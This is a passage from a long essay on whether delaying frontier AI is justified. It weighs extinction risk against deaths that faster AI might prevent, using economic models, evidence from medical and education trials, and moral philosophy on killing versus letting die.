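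It is unclear whether real people would make that sacrifice. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. Birth rates are also falling, and governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. This suggests that most people care more about those already alive, though they may still care about people who don't yet exist.

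Bostrom said in the same discussion that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, and that he regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics. Häggström finds this too convenient, since it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that readers will draw. The complaint is partly fair. Bostrom is open about the limits of his argument, but he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without qualification, when the analogy holds only if nobody beyond the present generation matters.

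### How much risk is worth taking for growth?

Poverty calls for a different calculation, because extra money matters less to people as they get richer, while extra years of life may not lose value in the same way. The economist Charles Jones has built several models of this. In a 2024 paper, which Bostrom summarises, Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year.

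Suppose, in such a model, that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Running the AI for a year then brings a gain worth 10 percent of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6 percent, so it is worth doing. But as people get richer, they have more to lose and need extra money less. They should stop running it when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

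How long people should keep the AI running depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, they should run it for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer, at a total risk of extinction of about 33 percent. If the dollar is worth a quarter as much, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, so growth alone is a shaky reason for accepting a large risk.

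Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also cuts death rates. Extra years of life don't lose their value when people become rich, and years of life are also what extinction takes away. In the surgery analogy, too, the benefit is mostly longer life, not wealth. Anyone who says that delay is deadly therefore needs evidence about medicine, because growth figures can't establish it.

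In an earlier paper, from 2016, Jones treated safety as a kind of luxury good. As societies get richer, they may rightly choose to spend more on staying alive and to restrain growth for the sake of safety. If so, a rich country's caution can be a sensible response to having more to lose rather than timidity. But the argument also gives some support to Andreessen's complaint about insulated elites, because a family living on a few dollars a day would gain much more from the same growth.

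### Future generations

In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom took an impersonal view, which also counts people who will exist only if humanity survives. As Barnett explains, Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread across space could eventually support far more than 10²³ human lives. Faster technology might save billions of people, a tiny number by comparison, so on this view even a very small cut in the risk of extinction would be worth more than any benefit of speed.

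The argument works for time as well. If a good future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth about ten million years, so a delay of a decade would hardly matter. Häggström, who knew Bostrom for work of this kind, was surprised to see him count only people alive today.

Barnett replies that the argument fits an asteroid better than AI. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would survive and might build their own civilisation. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", terrible for eight billion people but not for the long future. His reply works only if the AI civilisation would be worth having, which depends on whether its members could be conscious and what they would do with their time. Nobody knows the answer to either question, and I see no reason to assume the replacement would be as good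 as ours.

His other objection is stronger. If a calculation includes 10²³ possible lives, people alive now count for almost nothing in it, and a government could justify nearly any sacrifice of them by citing a tiny reduction in risk. One can reject that conclusion and still care whether humanity survives to 2150.

### A simple break-even sum

A rougher calculation avoids most of Bostrom's assumptions. Suppose a year's delay means that people die who would have lived if AI had arrived a year earlier, and let f be their share of that year's deaths. The delay then costs f × 62 million lives. Each percentage point that it takes off the chance of extinction saves, on average, 1 percent of 8.2 billion people, or 82 million. So the delay saves lives on balance if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than

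f × 62/82 = f × 0.76 percentage points

If earlier AI would have prevented every death that year, f is 1, and the delay has to cut the risk by more than 0.76 percentage points. If it would have prevented a tenth of them, f is 0.1, and the threshold falls to 0.076 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,300. The true value of f could be well below 1, if only because new treatments need trials and have to reach patients.

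Barnett's examples show how much f matters. His one-year delay saves an expected 820 million lives and loses at most 62 million, so it is worthwhile for any value of f. The ten-year delay saves 82 million. It loses 620 million if f is 1, as he seems to assume, but only 62 million if f is 0.1. This delay is worthwhile only if f is below about 0.13.

The same calculation applies to the three-month safety test that Andreessen's objection to "any deceleration" would rule out. If the test really held back cures for every cause of death, about 15 million people would die because of the delay, and the test would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.19 percentage points to save as many lives on average. That is a frightening number of deaths, and a company shouldn't cause such a delay just for paperwork, but a test with a 1 in 500 chance of preventing extinction would be worth it.

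The initial risk of extinction also sets an upper limit on how long people should wait. If that risk is 5 percent, a delay can't reduce it by more than five percentage points. Eliminating it completely would justify a delay of only about six and a half years with f at 1, or about 66 years with f at 0.1. A campaigner who wants a pause of several decades must therefore believe that the risk is large, that AI would save few lives in the meantime, or that future people's lives should count.

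The sum weights every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave those it saved another ten years each, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, counting years instead of lives would cut the break-even figure to a quarter, or 0.19 points when f is 1. If AI gave everyone 1,400 years, the two methods would produce almost the same figure. The sum also leaves out the poverty and pain that faster AI might relieve and the wars or pandemics it might prevent, which all count against delay.

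Counting future people strengthens the case for a delay, even if we include only those born over the next hundred years. There will be perhaps 12 billion of them, and including them lowers the break-even figure from 0.76 points to about 0.3.

Finally, the sum assumes that a delay makes AI safer. If Barnett is right that waiting hardly reduces the risk, even a small f makes delay a mistake. A pause that drove development into secret military projects could increase the risk, and people would also die for lack of a cure.

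## Would faster AI development help the sick and the poor?

The harm from delaying AI depends mostly on how many deaths AI would prevent and how soon, and Bostrom and Barnett largely assumed the answers. Whether their assumptions are realistic depends on what holds medicine back today and whether new treatments would reach the people most likely to die without them.

### A century of medicine in ten years

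Amodei made the fullest optimistic case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that "powerful AI" will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the five to ten years after it is built. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

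Amodei thinks more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of brilliant researchers could pursue them at once. Amodei concludes that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often.

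He expects this to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that he used no rigorous method to make these predictions and that their details will almost certainly be wrong.

Like Pinker, Amodei accepts that even with powerful AI, experiments have to wait for cells to grow. One experiment also often has to finish before the next can begin, so he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year. He is more hopeful about clinical trials. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a small benefit. A drug with three times the effect needs only about a ninth as many patients, which supports his argument. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked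 so well that regulators approved them within nine months.

The whole forecast depends on the AI doing what people want. Amodei says he spends so much time on the risks because they are the only obstacle to this future. A reader could therefore accept all his predictions about cures and still want to slow down, as Amodei now does.

### What AI had delivered by late 2026

Amodei has conceded that AI companies, including his own, haven't yet kept their big promises to the world. In a post quoted in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, he called this "by far the most accurate criticism" of them.

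The best evidence that AI already helps patients comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. In the other group, two radiologists read every image, as is usual in Europe.

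*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. An earlier analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and tend to be more dangerous. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 12 percent. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a proven reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The results also don't include deaths, but they are still a good reason for a country short of radiologists to use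 the software.

AI has done less for new drugs. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked in November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The candidates nearest to approval are these:

| Drug | Condition | What AI contributed | Stage | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds | FDA review | Decision in early 2027 |
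| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody so that it binds tightly and lasts longer | Phase 3 trials | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | Found the protein to block and designed the molecule | Phase 3 trial | About October 2029 |

Zasocitinib is an effective treatment for psoriasis, though the disease is rarely fatal. After 16 weeks, about 70 percent of patients taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo, and AJMC (2026) reports that a quarter to a third had completely clear skin. Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, identified the compound in 2020 using physics-based simulations and machine learning, but its research head rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". GB-0895 is an AI-designed protein only in a limited sense, because its makers say they used AI to optimise it.

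Rentosertib is the most interesting of the three for its potential to save lives, because it is meant to treat scarring of the lungs, which often kills people within a few years of diagnosis. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. The next trial will treat about 320 people for a year.

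Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, also describes a failure: a drug for the nerve disease ALS, identified with AI by Verge Genomics, that never got beyond an early trial. She reports that AI drugs have done better than others in Phase 1, which tests mainly for safety, but that this advantage may not last. Better Phase 1 results alone wouldn't change much. By the FDA's general figures, about 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 percent of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass Phase 3, so about 6 percent pass all three. If every drug passed Phase 1, the figure would still be only about 9 percent.

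In September 2026, Primack and Rychlewski reported in *AI is not yet driving drug development* on a review of AI drug development in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. The reviewers called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". They found that AI had become good at proposing drugs but had done little to show which ones would work in people, so AI drugs get stuck in Phase 2 trials, as other drugs do. Investors have put more than $40 billion into the field this decade.

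The best-known success, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In 2021 DeepMind released predictions for every protein in the human body. Researchers had needed about 50 years to work out half of them by hand. But AlphaFold learned from a public database of shapes that scientists had built up over decades, and they already had ways to check its answers. The reviewers in the Timmerman Report call it a magnificent achievement on a problem "unusually well suited to AI". For most questions about whether a drug will help a patient, the data are much poorer.

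However, the lack of approved drugs is only weak evidence about the best models of 2026, because even an excellent drug that someone began designing with them this year would probably not reach patients before the 2030s.

### Is intelligence what medicine lacks?

Emilia Javorsky, a physician who has run clinical trials and founded start-ups, thinks Amodei has misidentified the problem. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that data, trials, incentives and funding hold cancer research back more than a shortage of intelligence does. It is hard to call her callous about cancer, since her father died of cancer of the oesophagus. About 20 percent of patients survived for five years when he died, and fourteen years later the figure was 21.9 percent.

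She first argues that biology has no complete set of rules from which an AI could work out the answers, as it might in chess or mathematics. The AI has to learn from measurements, and those are poor. American hospitals designed their electronic records for billing, and as many as 70 percent of published biomedical findings fail when other researchers repeat the work, so an AI that learned from this literature would learn its mistakes too.

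Clinical trials are slow because diseases take time to develop. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), Javorsky says the COVID vaccines are a misleading precedent. People showed symptoms within about ten days of exposure, so researchers soon knew whether a vaccine worked, and they had already spent a decade developing the technology. A cancer trial often has to follow patients for five or six years. Researchers also can't rely on animal tests for an earlier answer, because 97 percent of cures in mice fail in humans, according to Javorsky.

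Even a good drug may never reach patients. Researchers used AI to discover an antibiotic called halicin and published tests of it in 2020, but nobody can buy it. Companies earn too little from new antibiotics to pay for the trials, and smarter AI wouldn't change that, because patients take antibiotics briefly and doctors hold new ones in reserve to prevent resistance.

Some of Javorsky's other evidence is weaker. She says that medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days without much effect on cancer deaths or drug approvals. The 73-day figure is a forecast from 2011, and the number of papers is a poor measure of intelligence, especially if most of the findings are wrong. The age-adjusted cancer death rate in the United States has also fallen by about a third since 1991, though less smoking accounts for much of this. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, roughly twice its yearly average in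 the 2000s.

She also compares the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute with the $540 billion that investors were expected to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. The comparison leaves out the drug industry, which spends more than $200 billion a year on research. Governments that slowed frontier AI also could not simply give the investors' money to cancer laboratories. Her employer, the Future of Life Institute, organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, so she has a stake in this debate, as Amodei does.

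Amodei anticipated much of her argument. He agrees that data are scarce and experiments slow, but thinks critics picture AI as a tool for analysing data already collected. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that would also design experiments, direct laboratory robots or human assistants, and invent better ways to measure things. Such a system could produce the missing data. It might grow human tissue that predicted a patient's response better than a mouse does, or find a biomarker (a measurable sign in the body) that showed within months whether a treatment was working. If a blood test could reliably replace five years of tracking survival, a trial might take one year instead of six.

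This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence isn't the bottleneck, since better measurement is partly a matter of ingenuity. It works less well for the last steps, because proving that a blood test predicts survival requires following patients until they die or recover. Transformer calls the reasoning circular, because AI could help validate the tests that would make trials faster, but would need data from slow trials to do so. The scientist Ruxandra Teslo makes the related point there that improving the odds that a drug works doesn't shorten the time needed to prove it.

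Some steps would remain slow however capable AI became:

- Some treatments show their effects only after years.
- A laboratory usually has to kill a cell to measure what is inside it, so nobody can watch every change in one living cell.
- Each trial needs volunteers with the right disease, and a thousand new drugs would compete for the same patients.
- Factories and clinics have to make and deliver the treatment, and patients have to agree to take it.

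Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that researchers cannot scale up measurements of how long a primate lives. This is a strong reason to doubt a quick cure for ageing, the treatment that contributes most to Bostrom's figures.

Javorsky makes a strong case that superintelligence would not cure cancer in a few months, but a weaker one that it would add little over twenty years. Amodei allows about a year from start to finish for a drug that works very well. That may be reasonable for an infection, but it looks too short for cancer or Alzheimer's disease unless AI first finds reliable biomarkers. Doctors will need years to find out whether those biomarkers are reliable.

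### Which benefits need frontier AI?

The Swedish trial used software called Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns in images. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 mammogram examinations. It isn't a general-purpose system, and a hospital could keep using it during a pause on frontier AI. The same is true of AlphaFold and the methods that found zasocitinib. The cancer vaccine that Moderna and Merck have taken into a Phase 3 trial uses AI to choose targets in each patient's tumour, but the companies were developing it years before ChatGPT appeared.

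Javorsky wants money and talent to go to tools like these. So far, the medical benefits measured in trials have come mostly from specialised systems, and delaying only the largest general-purpose models would have prevented few of them. But such a delay would postpone Amodei's virtual biologist, which needs broad scientific ability, as well as better general assistants for doctors and some of the help scientists now get with coding and planning their work.

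The two kinds of AI can overlap. A specialised program may need a general model to prepare its data, and a general model can use specialised programs. Frontier companies can also pay for unprofitable science, as Google did with AlphaFold. But those companies compete with hospitals and universities for chips and engineers, so a frontier slowdown could make specialised research cheaper. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

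A badly drafted law could directly restrict medical tools. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, because officials feared that such models could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a model that designs proteins, with about 10²⁴ operations. If the order had banned models above those thresholds instead of requiring reports, it would have blocked ESM3 but allowed most chatbots of the time.

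Rules that aren't about medicine could have the same effect. A cap on the sale of advanced chips would apply to a cancer laboratory as well as to OpenAI, unless the law made an exception. A frontier company could easily afford a million-dollar licence, but the fee might put a university spin-off out of business, and Javorsky says that small firms and universities make many of the useful tools. A pause could also forbid the sale of existing general models, and doctors who rely on them would then lose access.

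Lawmakers can avoid much of this by regulating only the training of the most capable general models and leaving existing ones in use. Biology models are a harder case, because the knowledge needed to design a vaccine overlaps with that needed to design a virus. Some restrictions on them may be worth a slower search for drugs, but lawmakers should justify those restrictions by the risk of biological weapons, not slip them into a law about superintelligence.

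### AI in Kenyan clinics and Nigerian schools

For people who seldom see a doctor, a moderately good adviser may help more than a brilliant new drug. Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where the clinicians are often not doctors and treat a wide range of complaints. In 2025 it tested AI Consult, a program built on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o. The program checked clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes, but the clinicians made the decisions.

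*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians who had an AI program with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and judged that clinicians with the program made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. This is a large improvement, and companies have since built much better models. Patients' outcomes weren't clearly better, though. When staff contacted them later, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Most people who visit such clinics recover anyway, so a study would need many more patients to detect an effect on serious illness or death. OpenAI helped run the study and had an interest in a good result.

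*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) describes a World Bank experiment in Edo State, Nigeria, in which secondary-school pupils took six weeks of after-school English lessons. They used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who had missed out on a place by lottery, enough to lift an average pupil above about 59 percent of the class. De Simone and colleagues equate the overall gains with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, which also shows how little pupils learn in an ordinary year. But the other pupils received no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra hours and the teachers.

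AI advice doesn't help everyone. Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya access to a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp and found no average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who were already doing well gained 15 to 20 percent, while struggling owners did about 10 percent worse, perhaps because they could not tell which suggestions to follow. If that pattern is common, AI may help the poor on average and still harm some of the poorest.

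All three projects used general-purpose models, so an early enough halt would have prevented them. But the six-month pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 would have applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Nigerian lessons could have gone ahead unchanged, and the Kenyan clinics might have waited half a year for GPT-4o or used its predecessor. Today the main obstacles to spreading such programs are a lack of electricity, internet access, trained staff and money. Better models alone wouldn't bring electricity to the around 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who have none at home.

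### How long do medicines take to reach the poor?

Amodei is less confident about poverty than about biology. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and says it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else. He has some grounds for hope, since health workers eradicated smallpox and a single-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to deliver than repeated treatment.

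Past medicines, however, have often been slow to reach poor countries. Doctors in rich countries began to treat HIV with effective drug combinations in 1996. The drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient a year until 2001, when the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination for $350. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them, roughly 2 percent of those who needed them. Millions died in the meantime of a disease that patients elsewhere were surviving. New vaccines for children have commonly taken 15 to 20 years to reach the poorest countries.

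Some recent medicines, though not all, have reached poor countries faster. People in rich countries began to receive COVID vaccines in December 2020, and a year later fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a single dose. But the first supplies of lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, reached Eswatini and Zambia in November 2025, five months after American approval, because international donors had arranged to buy them in advance.

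Many of the poor also die of diseases that medicine can already treat. Tuberculosis kills more than 1.2 million people a year, although doctors have had effective drugs for decades, and malaria kills about 600,000. Patients need someone to diagnose them in time and supply the drugs. AI could help with both, as the work in Nairobi suggests, but a delay in discovering new drugs would not cause most of these deaths.

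For a patient in Malawi in 1999, it would have made no difference whether scientists had found HIV drugs in 1996 or 1997 if the drugs had remained unaffordable until 2003. When access takes that long, governments and companies can save more lives by shortening the wait than by speeding up the discovery slightly. This weakens the claim that cautious people are the ones who fail the poor. People who demand faster AI for the sake of the poor, but have no plan for getting treatments to them, are relying on a process that has often taken ten years or more.

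### Growth, jobs and what people want

Poor countries would gain more from lasting economic growth than from any single medicine. Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which their economies grow by 20 percent a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 per person would rise to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, close to China's roughly $13,000. But the region's population grows by about 2.5 percent a year, so if the 20 percent refers to the whole economy, income per person would reach only about $9,600 in ten years. That would still be a nearly fivefold increase, and no large economy has ever grown so fast for so long.

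There is little evidence that faster AI development would help the poor. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies but only 26 percent in low-income countries, where more people farm or trade on a small scale. This difference protects poor countries from some job losses but also limits what they gain. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), a later paper by Fund economists, projects that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. People in poor countries could then become better off and still fall further behind people in rich ones.

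AI could increase or reduce the work that rich countries send abroad. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2023), studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14 percent, and by about a third for beginners. A company might respond by hiring more such agents, or it might soon need very few. Countries such as South Korea grew rich by exporting what their workers made cheaply, and Amodei concedes that automation could make this harder for countries that haven't yet industrialised. Slower development of frontier AI would give those countries more time to adapt, but it would also delay the gains.

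Polls suggest that people outside rich countries are more hopeful about AI. In an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford's AI Index for 2025, about 80 percent of Indonesians and 77 percent of Thais thought that products using AI do more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Cautious people in California should take this seriously before they speak for the rest of the world. But Indonesia and Thailand are middle-income countries, and Ipsos surveys people online, which misses most of the very poor. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that only 12 percent of Kenyans and 14 percent of Indians had heard a lot about AI. Someone in Jakarta who likes a translation app may also have no opinion about superintelligence. The polls are evidence that people want useful AI, but they offer very little evidence of how much risk people would accept to get it a year earlier.

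### The likely cost of a one-year delay

A one-year delay in frontier AI would cause few deaths during that year, because patients would still have existing treatments. Most of the deaths would come later, when treatments that depended on that year's progress arrived late. A rough estimate of the deaths is the product of four numbers: the 62 million people who die each year, the share of deaths that frontier AI would eventually make preventable, the share of those patients whom the treatments would reach, and the number of years by which a one-year delay in AI would postpone the treatments.

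Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so even curing every cancer would prevent only about 16 percent of deaths. To prevent most deaths, AI would also have to prevent or cure heart disease and infections, and slow ageing.

The third quantity is probably below one year. Rentosertib's trial would continue during a pause, and if a future drug had to wait for patients or a factory anyway, designing it later might delay it by only a few months. The quantity could exceed a year if a pause drove away investors or a clumsy law stopped specialised research.

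| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths that frontier AI would make preventable | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Patients whom the treatments would reach | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Resulting delay in treatments | 0.2 years | 0.4 years | 0.8 years |
| Lives lost | 0.3 million | 3.7 million | 24 million |

The low case is close to Javorsky's view, and the high case to Amodei's. In the middle case, AI speeds up discovery a great deal, but trials still take years and treatments for ageing come much later. The middle case fits the evidence of 2026 best, though every figure in the table is a guess, and changing two of them slightly could double the result. By the break-even calculation, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points in the low case, 0.05 in the middle case and 0.3 in the high case to prevent as many deaths as it caused.

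Several million deaths would be terrible, comparable to a few years of deaths from malaria and tuberculosis combined. Anyone who proposes a delay should be willing to name such a figure. Emma Pierson, an AI researcher with a high inherited risk of breast cancer, does so in her own case when she says that she would wait longer for a cure. But even the high figure is well below half of the deaths from all causes in a year, and it is about eighty times the low one.

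The greatest uncertainty is whether AI can slow ageing, since most people who escape one disease of old age soon die of another. If it can, the high estimate may be too low, and each person saved could gain decades. Otherwise, many of the people counted in the table would live only a few years longer. Policy matters almost as much. If donors planned ahead, as they did for lenacapavir, AI could save more people, and delaying it would do more harm. Results from the present Phase 3 trials, due between 2028 and 2029, will give the first good indication of whether drugs found with AI succeed more often than those found by older methods.

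## Is it callous to accept deaths that faster AI might prevent?

The middle estimate suggests that a one-year delay in frontier AI would lead to several million more deaths. If so, people who ask for such a delay are accepting those deaths. Andreessen calls this a form of murder. The Center for Humane Technology disputes a milder version of the charge, that anyone who slows AI is "essentially letting people die". Some philosophers see a very large moral difference between killing people and letting them die, and others see none.

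### Killing and letting die

Murder ordinarily means killing someone deliberately and without justification. An official who delays an AI system doesn't want any patient to die, and the patients die of cancer or malaria, not of anything the official does to them. So the charge of murder is literally false. But Andreessen could say that delay is just as bad as murder, even if it isn't murder.

Philippa Foot argues against this in *Killing and Letting Die* with two stories. In Rescue I, people in a jeep are hurrying to save five others from the incoming tide. They hear of one more person in danger elsewhere but have to leave him to die, because stopping would mean losing the five. In Rescue II, they can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the narrow road, who is in no danger except from the jeep. In both stories, one person dies if the rescuers go on to save the five, but Foot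 thinks they may do so only in Rescue I.

She explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of rights. People have a right to be free from interference, and sometimes also a right to goods or services. Interfering with someone is usually harder to justify than withholding help. Someone who starts the chain of events that leads to a death has interfered, while someone who lets an existing chain continue has only failed to help.

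On Foot's view, a regulator who delays a technology to prevent a greater disaster is like the rescuers in Rescue I. Disease is already killing the patients, and the regulator lets it continue to protect a larger number of people. The companies that build the technology are harder to defend. Foot says we could not make a substance that would save many people if we knew that making it would expose one person to deadly fumes, even as a side effect. A company whose superintelligence might kill bystanders while producing cures would be doing something similar, although the fumes are certain to kill and the AI is not.

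In another of Foot's cases, someone diverts a runaway tram from a track with five people on it to a track with one. She allows this because he only redirects a danger that already exists. Similarly, she says we may divert a flood towards fewer people, but we may not start a flood to stop a fire. Accelerationists could appeal to the tram case by arguing that everyone now alive will die of something, so perhaps superintelligence would also just replace one danger with another. But an AI that killed everyone would be a new danger, like a flood started to stop a fire.

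James Rachels (1975) argues in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones goes into the bathroom with the same plan for his own cousin, but sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under, and watches him drown. Rachels thinks Jones is no better than Smith. He says killing usually seems worse than letting die because murderers usually have worse motives than, say, doctors who stop a treatment out of mercy.

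If Rachels is right, a regulator can't escape criticism by pointing out that the disease caused the deaths, because letting someone die is a decision that can be wise or foolish, kind or cruel. But his argument doesn't make the regulator a murderer. Smith and Jones are equally bad because both want the child dead for money. A regulator who lets people die to save more people has a very different motive, and whether the decision is right then depends on how many people it saves and how many die.

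Rachels's view also has an implication that Andreessen would not want. If letting people die is as bad as killing them, then anyone who buys a winter coat or a second house instead of giving the money to Oxfam does something seriously wrong. Foot uses the coat to show how implausible this is, since hardly anyone thinks that buying a coat instead of donating is as bad as murdering someone to pay for it.

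Foot replies to the bathtub example that adults have a special duty to look after children, so Jones breaks a serious duty too. Killing and letting die can be equally bad in that case without being equally bad in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Warren Quinn's further reply that the distinction affects how much it takes to justify an act, not how much blame people deserve when they have no justification. This seems right. Regulators need a much weaker reason to delay a cure than to poison a patient, but if they have no good reason, they may be as much to blame as if they had killed.

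### Preventing a rescue

A government ban on a company building a new AI model is harder to defend than a refusal to fund a cancer laboratory, because the ban stops someone else from helping, while the refusal only withholds the government's own money.

Philosophers have examined this difference through cases in which someone withdraws protection from others. In an example from Jeff McMahan, a person jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath, and an enemy pulls the net away. In another, a man learns that his accountant is about to donate a tenth of the man's income to save lives in a poor village, and phones to stop the payment. Both remove something that would have saved lives, but most people would say that the enemy killed and that the man on the phone let people die. McMahan thinks it matters who provided the protection, and whether it was already working or would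 have needed more effort from the person who withdrew it.

Others classify these cases differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as a separate category, and thinks it is worse than letting someone die if the means of rescue belong to someone else. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland rank preventing a rescue between doing harm and allowing harm. Samuel Rickless follows Foot and counts removing a barrier as a way of allowing harm.

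On most of these accounts, it matters who slows AI down. A company that pauses its own training is like the man who keeps his own money, but a government that stops every company is interfering with other people's means of rescue and needs a better reason. Still, a ban differs from pulling away the firefighter's net. That net would have worked and removing it protected nobody, whereas superintelligence is untested and might kill everyone.

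American law has a similar rule that anyone who intentionally prevents a third person from giving necessary aid is liable for the harm that results. The New York Appellate Division quoted it in *Barnes v. Dungan et al* (1999), where the complaint alleged that the defendants had stopped a co-worker from giving someone CPR. The Abigail Alliance, a patients' group, used the same principle against the FDA. It argued that the agency was interfering with the rescue of terminally ill people by denying them access to drugs that had passed only the first phase of testing.

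A panel of judges accepted the argument in 2006, but the full court reversed the decision a year later. According to *Health Law* (2013), the two rulings differed on whether the FDA was preventing patients from rescuing themselves. The D.C. Circuit (2007) held that the principle covers only necessary aid, and that nobody can know whether a drug is necessary until the trials are over. Most experimental drugs do no good, and some do harm. One heart drug had raised deaths by 28 percent in a larger trial. The vote was 8 to 2, and SCOTUSblog reports that the dissenters thought a right to save one's own life was at stake. They accused the majority of confusing "necessary" with "sufficient", since a patient with no other treatment may need an unproven drug even though it may fail.

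The majority's point applies strongly to AI, because most of the cures that people hope for don't exist yet. The dissenters have a point too, since a small chance is worth a lot to someone who has no other chance. But the Alliance's members asked to risk only their own lives. Someone could consistently let them take the drugs and still forbid a technology that might kill other people.

### The invisible graveyard

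The best-known argument that regulators kill by delay is about drug approval. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok points out that when the FDA approves a bad drug, some of the victims can be identified, and newspapers tell their stories. When it fails to approve a good one, people also die, but they lie in an "invisible graveyard" because nobody knows which of them the drug would have saved.

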